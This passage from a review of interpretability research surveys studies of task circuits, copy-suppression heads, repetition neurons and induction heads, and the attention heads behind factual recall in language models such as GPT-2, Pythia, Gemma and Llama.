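Li and Subramani removed circuits for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B.

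For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of those examples. They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons in place of components.

Removing that much of a model could lower accuracy on anything. As a control, they also removed random sets from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. To measure specificity, they compared the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other five:

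specificity gap for A = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over all other tasks B

Here drop(A, B) is the accuracy, in percentage points, that the model loses on task A when task B's circuit is removed. A gap of zero means that A's own circuit matters no more to A than the other circuits do.

| Units and scoring method | Reuse across examples | Loss beyond random control | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
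| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The table gives the median reuse, which is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The loss beyond the random control is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly consistent. The contrast also holds with mean ablation instead of zero ablation, where the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

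The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

The makeup of the addition circuit explains the near-zero gap for EAP-IG components. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of those blocks and no heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would disable almost any task, so the test was unlikely to find an effect specific to addition. The random control also fails because only two MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to draw from. Llama-3.2-3B has the same problem, since its addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. The near-zero gap is good evidence that component circuits of this size fail to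 isolate a task, but weaker evidence that the models have no task-specific components.

Neuron circuits exclude attention heads, so the comparison with them changes the type of component as well as its size. This probably matters for IOI, which relies heavily on heads. Removing IOI's neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Removing another task's neuron circuit can lower accuracy substantially, even when removing the task's own circuit lowers it much more. In Gemma-2-2B, addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy on average when another task's neuron circuit was removed, and 55% to 100% when their own was removed.

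Sparse autoencoder features, units that a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations, gave results close to those for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the average gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference.

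Features also help explain the IOI result. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

### Shared and exclusive parts

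Even when two circuits overlap heavily, each usually has some components that the other lacks, and those might be the task-specific ones. To check, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts and removed each part separately. For this test, they used only components that appeared in the circuit for every example.

Removing the shared part caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. The parts exclusive to addition were specific to that task. When they were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive part lowered accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. These five exclusive parts may be errors of the scoring method, or they may contribute to their tasks without being enough to support them.

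In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. L4H10 sends about 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker, a common pattern for a head with nothing useful to copy. L15H18 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, and it tends to select what the task requires: the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI. L9H21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and attends more to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

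L15H18 looks like a general head for finding relevant tokens, but this description is based on attention patterns from 16 prompts per task. Nobody has yet determined what the 14 MLP blocks do in each task.

Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, which has public checkpoints. Here they counted only components that recurred in at least 95% of examples. These components made up 44% to 67% of an example's circuit within the first 32 billion tokens of training, but mostly less than 20% later. The model therefore did not settle on a more uniform set of components as training went on. Specificity is harder to track over time because accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance until the final phase of training.

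### When two methods trace different circuits

The choice of scoring method changed the component circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task and model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

An index of 0.23 is still well above chance, since two random sets each containing a tenth of the components would score about 0.05. EAP-IG's circuits overlap across tasks partly because the method selects nearly all the MLP blocks every time. But RelP's circuits for different tasks also overlapped, by about 0.38.

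An overlap figure such as the 78% for IOI and Colored Objects therefore depends partly on the method used, and figures from different methods are not comparable. The broader contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because it appeared with both methods. Claims about a particular head or MLP block need to be confirmed by direct patching.

### Neurons in larger models

Li and Subramani tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and larger models might have room for more specialised parts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a crossed removal on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

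One study used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. It then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from an altered prompt and measured accuracy on every other task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in different domains.

| Domain of the removed neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
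|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Evidently, even a fairly small overlap can include the neurons that matter most.

Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary and prompt formats, which could produce the same pattern without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity and found that neuron overlap still provided extra information about the domain. They also tested GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, and found that it separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

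These results agree with those from the smaller models in that dissimilar tasks share few neurons. Li and Subramani compared few closely related tasks, but Han and colleagues compared many, and their results suggest that some neurons are specific to a family of tasks rather than a single task.

### Keeping only another task's circuit

When researchers keep only one task's circuit, they measure its faithfulness on another task, meaning the share of the model's performance that survives:

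faithfulness = (circuit − altered) / (full model − altered)

Each term is a score on the task, and "altered" is the model's score on the altered prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuit overlap with cross-task faithfulness in GPT-2 small. The two usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.86 for overlap in components, but mostly because of pairs of circuits that shared almost nothing or almost everything. Moderate overlap was a poor predictor of faithfulness. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and the circuit for naming the country of a capital had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably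 helped it perform other tasks.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extended the comparison to five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, which concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, which used language for something else, such as IOI or recalling a capital. If the models had one distinct system for the form of language, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and very little with the functional ones.

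Circuit overlap did not separate the formal tasks from the functional ones. The median Jaccard index for connections was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. Faithfulness separated the groups somewhat, with a median of 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task. Across the groups, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks were grouped together, and the grouping was clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons.

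The grouping is real but weak. A faithfulness of 0.11 means the circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance, so in practice most of these circuits cannot do each other's tasks.

Every circuit in that study included every MLP block, as Li and Subramani's results would suggest, but the overlap between component circuits was generally low. This is partly because the circuits contained many heads. The component circuits contained about a quarter of the model on average, which in Llama-3 8B would be roughly 264 components. At most 32 of these could be MLP blocks, so the heads largely determine the overlap. Li and Subramani's Gemma circuits, by contrast, consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. When Hanna and colleagues removed the connections common to all tasks from the comparison, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

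### Combining two circuits

If circuits are reusable modules, joining two of them might produce an ability that neither has alone. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a 58-million-parameter model they had trained to edit strings of symbols. To find a neuron-level circuit for each of ten operations, they trained a mask to keep as few neurons as possible while preserving the model's output. They then ran each circuit on the other operations.

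Given the string ABC, "copy" produces ABC, "repeat" produces ABCABC, "reverse" produces CBA, and "echo" repeats the last symbol to produce ABCC. The table gives the accuracy of some circuits when everything else is ablated.

| Circuit kept | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Repeat and reverse combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

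The repeat circuit can perform both the copy and repeat tasks. The copy circuit cannot repeat, even though repeating is just copying twice. This difference makes sense if the repeat circuit contains what is needed to copy, plus something that starts the second copy.

Overlap was again a poor predictor of how well a circuit performed on another task. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had some of the highest overlaps, with Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42, but none of the three scored above 27% on another's task.

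The combined circuit scored 78% on echo, although its two parts scored only 6% and 0%. However, the full model had already learned echo in training, and adding neurons to a circuit restores more of that model. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the added neurons may shift the activations towards an operation the model has already learned. Adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead would help to distinguish composition from recovery of the model's existing ability. The combined circuit also lost most of its ability to reverse, so the two circuits interfered with each other even though combining them improved echo.

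### A common algorithm or general machinery

Two tasks may share a component because they use the same algorithm, such as finding the relevant item and copying it. Or the component may do something that almost every task needs, such as turning word fragments into a representation of the whole word. Li and Subramani argue that earlier overlap studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, cannot show which explanation is correct.

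That is a fair criticism of overlap figures, but Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the inhibition heads, and general machinery alone would not predict how the mover heads responded. There is no comparable evidence for most of the MLP blocks that recur across circuits, and general machinery seems the more likely explanation for them.

An experiment that removed only heads gives some support to the idea of a common algorithm. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads in Pythia-410M that responded to how often two symbols appeared in a prompt. They then gave the model sixteen written reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not open", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Removing eight heads chosen using only the symbol prompts lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 points, while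 removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The heads therefore matter for both tasks. Showing that they specifically weigh evidence would also require measuring unrelated tasks, because removing heads that every task needs could produce the same drop.

The difference matters when editing a model. If two tasks share an algorithm, changing it should affect both in related ways. Repairing the heads that copy names might also improve how the model copies colours, and an editor would know which tasks to check for side effects. If the tasks instead share general-purpose components, an edit aimed at one behaviour could damage tasks that seem unrelated.

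Removal results probably exaggerate this danger, because setting a whole MLP block to zero is much cruder than changing a few of its weights. Even if every task needs a block, an editor might be able to change a single fact stored there. The neuron results suggest that such targeted changes are possible, but the neurons that recur across a task's examples cover only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so an edit to them might work on some prompts and fail on others. Editors therefore need to test a change on reworded prompts for the same task as well as on unrelated tasks.

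## Heads that copy earlier text and heads that hold copying back

The studies described so far start from a task and look for the components behind it. That approach can misrepresent a component that does the same thing in many kinds of text. On IOI, for instance, L10H7 in GPT-2 small attends to the right name and lowers that name's logit, which looks like a mistake. Researchers can instead pick one head and study what it does in ordinary text.

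In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head mainly does one thing, which they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 lowers that token's logit.

### How L10H7 lowers a repeated token

In the main example, the prompt "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". Components before head L10H7 predict "love", which is already in the text. At "and", this prediction shapes L10H7's query, which matches the key at "love", so the head attends there. Its output then lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more probable, although L10H7 does not directly raise the logit of "war" and does not need information about the proverb.

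McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model predicts partway through. This method multiplies an intermediate state of the residual stream by the unembedding, as if the model ended there. They then sampled from the 5% of positions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, the repeated token was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose predictions it lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the model's prediction of a second "Adobe", and the actual next word was "passwords".

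### Evidence from the weights

These cases come from the positions where L10H7 matters most. To check the whole vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues worked from the head's weights.

They first calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The result held up fairly well in real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

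The head often lowers related forms of a word too. After attending to "prisons", it may lower "prison" even more than "prisons" itself. This makes sense if the head serves to prevent repetition, because the next mention of a word may have a different ending or capitalisation.

Next, they tested where the head attends. For each token, they built an artificial query from its unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared the query with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the query best matched the token's own key.

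L10H7 might simply be matching identical tokens, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens in the input and to predict them in the output. To check this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with queries that represented an input token instead of a prediction. The match was much weaker, so the head seems to respond to the model's predictions.

Real queries and keys are messier than these artificial ones. When the researchers reduced the keys in real text to the idealised version, attention to the important tokens typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The weights show that the mechanism is available for almost every token, but we cannot fully predict from them how strongly the head will use it.

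### What the 76.9% measures

To estimate how much of L10H7's effect is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. In the "love and war" example, this keeps the reduction in the logit for "love" and discards any other effect.

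They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical. As a baseline, they mean-ablated L10H7's entire direct contribution to the logits:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL, copy suppression kept) / (average KL, nothing kept)

For example, if removing the whole direct contribution produced an average divergence of 0.1, and keeping copy suppression reduced it to 0.0231, the formula would give 76.9%, which is the result reported for OpenWebText. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the figure was 88.1%.

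The calculation leaves out L10H7's effects through later components, although most of the head's benefit comes through the direct path. It also reuses the head's attention weights from the original run, so it measures what the head does with the tokens it attends to but doesn't explain why one token gets 40% of the attention and another 10%. When the researchers recomputed the attention from the strength of each token's prediction alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% when they also allowed for related words and fitted an adjustment for every token.

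How much of L10H7's effect copy suppression accounts for also depends on the measure. Keeping only copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the model's loss, which rises as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. But it preserved only 45% of the absolute changes in loss, where increases and decreases cannot cancel out. L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as better, and the method captures the head's small effects less well.

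A high score also does not prove that a head is a copy suppressor. L10H7 scored highest among the heads in the last three layers, but many others scored above 50%. The percentage is most convincing alongside the evidence from the weights, which is more specific to L10H7.

### Why the same head looks different on different tasks

Researchers had already found heads like L10H7 in two settings. On repeated sequences, Olsson and colleagues saw "anti-copying" heads, which attend to the same token as an induction head but lower that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. In IOI, L10H7 and L11H10 are the negative heads, or "negative name movers".

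Copy suppression explains what L10H7 does both on repeated text and in IOI. On repeated text, induction heads predict the token that followed last time, and L10H7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", and L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Both cases require only a prediction that matches something earlier in the text, so the head needs no special mechanism for names or repeated sequences.

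McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several models on both behaviours. Among heads that showed both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 scored highest on both. This correlation does not show that every anti-induction head works like L10H7, whose weights they examined in much more detail. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses the same effect as a possible explanation for why some heads favour the true answer in conflict prompts.

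Training can produce a head that lowers the logits of right answers because the head cannot distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, and weakening them all slightly can help if the copying components are too confident. Suppose that, without L10H7, a model gives "love" a probability of 60%, and L10H7 then lowers its logit by 1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that comes next.

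| Next word | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 60% | 36% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| war | 30% | 48% | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| any other word | 10% in total | 16% in total | varies | 0.48 lower |

In this invented example, the head adds 0.52 to the loss when "love" is right and removes 0.48 when it is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is right less than about 48% of the time. If the original 60% was accurate, the head makes the model worse on average. Suppression is useful when earlier components copy too readily, but it raises the loss whenever the repeated word is correct. Every IOI example is a case of this kind, because the right answer is always a name from the prompt.

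L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads increase its overconfidence. L11H10 has a similar effect to L10H7, and so does L8H10, one of the inhibition heads in IOI. The last-layer damping that Lv and colleagues found also reduces confidence but does not depend on a repeated token.

McDougall and colleagues do not claim that these heads form because they improve calibration, which could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. A suppressing head can even have the opposite effect. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes one, in small models trained to sort lists, that slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. It works in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot read that head's prediction.

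Suppressing heads also interact with each other. When L10H7 lowers a token's logit, L11H10 suppresses that token less, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. In IOI, suppression also weakens when the name movers are removed, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair.

### Repetition neurons

When copying is too strong, a language model can get stuck repeating a phrase, especially under greedy decoding, where it always outputs the highest-scoring token.

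Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that contribute to such loops. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they measured how much its average activation changed from the 30 tokens before the repetition began to the 30 tokens after. The neurons with the largest increases, which they call repetition neurons, were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers.

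Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Zeroing random neurons had less effect. Adding 1 to the repetition neurons' activations made ordinary text turn repetitive more often. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about stainless steel sinks and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to encourage copying from the context, not just outputting common words. But activating random neurons also caused much repetition, so disturbing a model in almost any way can start a loop.

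Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers in which repetition neurons and induction heads occur and found only a partial match. Some peaks coincided in Gemma-2B, but there was no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or Llama-3.2-3B. Repetition neurons might be the next step after induction heads, but even being in the same layer would be weak evidence of this, since it does not show that one uses the other's output.

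### Removing the heads and neurons together

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested the connection more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model ten labelled examples and asked it to label another. In one task, "XHXH" counted as a pattern and "ZEWF" did not. Other tasks used sequences with a different structure or pairs of words from particular categories.

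They ablated either 250 repetition neurons from the early, middle or late layers, or the top 3% of induction heads (31 of 1,024). They then measured recall, the percentage of true patterns that the model labelled correctly.

| Components removed | Change in recall across the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Early repetition neurons | −2 to +1 points |
| Middle repetition neurons | −2 to −7 points |
| Late repetition neurons | −38 to −68 points |
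| Induction heads | −53 to −77 points |
| Late repetition neurons and induction heads | more than −90 points on three tasks |

Removing random neurons and heads together had almost no effect, so the neurons and heads under study both matter for recognising patterns. With both groups removed, the model almost never gives the pattern label when it should.

The drop in recall on sequences with a pattern overstates the loss of ability, though. When the induction heads were removed, the model's accuracy on sequences without a pattern rose by 3 to 38 points, so part of the drop must come from the model answering "no pattern" more often. Averaging accuracy on the two kinds of sequence gives a drop of 19 to 31 points, which is still large.

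Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, but the joint ablation does not establish this. If the neurons depended entirely on the heads, removing the heads would already silence them, and removing the neurons as well would change little. The extra damage from removing both fits better with two groups that each contribute something of their own, though one may also influence the other. Measuring the neurons' activations after removing the heads would be a more direct test.

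In a separate experiment on 100 texts that had become repetitive, removing the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of induction heads also reduced it sharply, but removing more brought some repetition back. Removing random heads reduced repetition slightly.

Removing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition while mostly preserving the model's ability to learn from examples. In translation into English, it lowered BLEU, a score for similarity to a human translation, by less than 1 point, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points. The late neurons sustain repetition loops but also support useful copying, so an edit aimed at one affects the other.

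### Induction head toxicity

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute excessive repetition mainly to induction heads. They asked five instruction-tuned models to repeat a word a given number of times, from 2 to 512. As the number rose, the models increasingly overshot it and sometimes continued until they reached the length limit.

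Their measure of "toxicity" is the induction heads' share of all the heads' influence on the next token:

toxicity = total influence of induction heads / total influence of all heads

The study measures each head's influence by patching, and counts it as positive whether the head makes the repeated token more or less likely. It classifies the top 2% of heads on a copying test as induction heads, and calls the model's state toxic when these heads account for at least 65% of the total influence of all heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the induction heads' share rose sharply during runaway repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions.

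A high share does not show the theory's claim that induction heads prevent other heads from contributing, since the share could rise just because the induction heads become more active. The measure also ignores signs, so it cannot separate heads that support copying from heads like L10H7 that oppose it. The accompanying proof that toxicity makes predictions ever more certain adds little to the measurements, because it assumes that induction heads dominate the logits and suppress the alternatives.

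To stop the runaway repetition, Wang, Yin and colleagues divided the output of the induction heads by log(t + 2), where t is the number of tokens generated so far. After 512 tokens, the output is about one-sixth as large. If the heads' influence shrinks in proportion, a toxicity of 0.65 falls to 0.23. Halving the output at every token did not stop the repetition, but the gradual reduction did. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 2.21 to 2.25.

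The experiment supports a causal role for induction heads, but whether it restored control over the length is less clear. The paper describes the adjusted model as accurate up to 512 repetitions, but elsewhere reports an average of only 118.9 for a target of 512.

Induction heads probably don't explain every loop, either. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two ways of getting the same repetitive text from Pythia-1.4B. In one, the model fell into a loop by itself while continuing a natural sentence. In the other, the prompt already contained the phrase twice, which encouraged copying. They estimated whether each head supported the token that would continue the loop or the most likely alternative.

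L4H4 and L9H9 supported the loop in both conditions, but after natural text they peaked later, once the model had produced some repetition to copy. Other heads were specific to one condition. When the prompt encouraged copying, a few heads opposed the loop, and they grew stronger and more numerous with each cycle. After natural text, many heads supported the loop somewhat, and none opposed it appreciably.

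The growing opposition resembles copy suppression, which should strengthen as the model becomes more confident in a repeated prediction. But natural loops also contain confident repeated predictions, so copy suppression alone would not explain why the opposition is missing there. Mahaut and Franzon chose natural prompts that had already led to loops, which may have excluded texts in which opposing heads succeeded. They also did not remove the opposing heads, so it is unclear whether those heads help models escape repetition.

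Some models may also be more prone to repetition than others. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), artificially activating features linked to repetition had a larger effect in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

### How common opposing contributions are

Heads such as L10H7 are easy to notice because their opposition is strong and concentrated, but weaker opposition is widespread. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and from the separate output channels of attention heads. Across 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, a net total of 10 would combine positive contributions of 80 with negative ones of 70.

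Opposition on this scale changes the apparent size of a circuit. In a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, opposing contributions totaled 20 times the net contribution. It took 53 neurons and channels to reach 90% of the net contribution, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored.

Most of this opposition does not seem to target particular tokens. Oskin looked at pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but earlier text led the model to confidently predict different tokens. At each position, one of these two candidates won and the other lost. The loser's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the push against it was no greater than against any other token. If models often rejected candidates by suppressing them, the push against the loser should have been strong. The winner had more support, typically by three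 to five logits. Oskin concludes that there are no "not this" circuits and that the opposing contributions are mostly a by-product of how the model carries information between layers.

That conclusion is in tension with copy suppression, but the test was not designed to find it. L10H7 responds to tokens that appeared earlier in the text, and the losing candidate in the test need not have appeared there. A suppressed token can also keep a positive total, as "Mary" does in IOI. L10H7 has 64 output channels, and their individual effects may look unremarkable even when their sum is large. Oskin's result is better evidence that targeted suppression is unusual than that it never happens.

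*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of opposition, between the vectors that whole layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern developed during training, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer opposed it.

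Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This process is probably separate from copy suppression, because it occurs on nearly every token, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and is absent from GPT-2, where the evidence for copy suppression is strongest.

### Copy suppression beyond GPT-2 small

McDougall and colleagues repeated the test of whether a head attends to the token being predicted in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly opposed the right answer on IOI. The researchers also saw weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models. Unlike GPT-2, those models use different vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so copy suppression doesn't require shared vectors, though sharing them might make it stronger. The researchers don't give a full account of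 any head in GPT-2 medium or Pythia like the one they give for L10H7.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* scores heads in Pythia with the ablation that keeps only copy suppression. This is a practical way to search for candidates, but high scores need support from other tests because many ordinary heads in GPT-2 small scored above 50%.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, identified one suppressing head in each of three Pythia models by finding the head whose replacement reduced performance on IOI the most.

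| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 93% | 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 34% | 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 53% | 1.59 |

The attention figures are for the second mention of the repeated name. All three heads lower that name's logit, as L19H1 does in GPT-2 medium, whereas L10H7 lowers the correct name's logit. The selection method could not have found a head like L10H7 because it selected heads that were necessary for correct answers.

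The Pythia heads might still be copy suppressors that respond to an earlier prediction of the repeated name, or they might detect the repetition directly, whatever the model is predicting. To tell which, researchers would need to change the earlier prediction while keeping the text the same, and study the heads on ordinary text as McDougall and colleagues did. So far, L10H7 is the only head with detailed evidence of copy suppression across ordinary text, and it is unknown whether the largest current models have an equivalent.

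## Prompts that set a remembered fact against a stated falsehood

On IOI prompts, L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name, which is already in the text. In a conflict prompt, the answer already in the text is false, so the same operation should make the model more accurate. Studies of conflict prompts did find that L10H7 favours the remembered fact, but this left open whether L10H7 and similar heads recall facts or only suppress copying. Knowing how the model raises the score of a remembered answer when nothing contradicts it helps distinguish the two.

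### How support for a remembered answer adds up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied recall in Pythia-2.8B with 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

They measured each head's direct contribution to the logits and calculated how much of it came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much from the relation ("is in the country of"). This gave them three kinds of head:

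- A subject head gets over ten times as much of its support for the right answer from the subject as from the relation.
- A relation head gets over ten times as much from the relation as from the subject.
- A mixed head falls between these limits.

Subject heads promote words associated with the subject, even when the prompt asks about something else. For example, a subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type, such as countries, with no preference for the correct one. The researchers replaced the outputs of the main relation heads for sports with their outputs from a prompt about a different athlete, and performance did not fall on average. Mixed heads do both. The MLP blocks at the final position mostly promote the whole category of answers, as relation heads do.

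All four sources therefore promote wrong answers too. On the Colosseum prompt, the model's top prediction was "Italy", followed by "Albania" (a country, but the wrong one) and "Rome" (the right place, but not a country). An invented example shows how "Italy" can still win clearly:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 1 | 2 |
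| MLP blocks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total logit | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Only "Italy" gets support from every source. The subject heads support "Rome" just as much, and the relation heads and MLP blocks support "Greece" just as much. But the total for "Italy" is 3 higher than the total for "Greece", which makes "Italy" about 20 times as probable after the softmax. Without the subject heads, this lead would shrink to 1, and "Italy" would be less than three times as probable as "Greece".

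In Pythia-2.8B, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the logit.

Chughtai and colleagues also cut each group's direct path to the logits. On the country prompts, this raised the loss by between 207% (MLP blocks) and 710% (relation heads). The effects were less even on other prompts. Cutting the subject heads' path raised the loss by only 17% on prompts about sports, and cutting the relation heads' path raised it by 11% on prompts about nutrients. Recall draws on several sources, but for some facts it depends very little on one of them.

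The groups are also less distinct in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. Its head L26H6 attends to the relation, as a relation head does, but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the preference for the right sport disappeared. Information about the athlete had evidently reached the relation's tokens before L26H6 attended to them.

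Chughtai and colleagues infer from this that, in IOI, a component that raises every name adds equally to the logits for "Mary" and "John", so it cancels out of the logit difference even though the model needs it to predict a name at all. Conflict prompts usually compare two answers of the same type, so the logit difference also misses components that raise every answer of that type.

### Adding the falsehood

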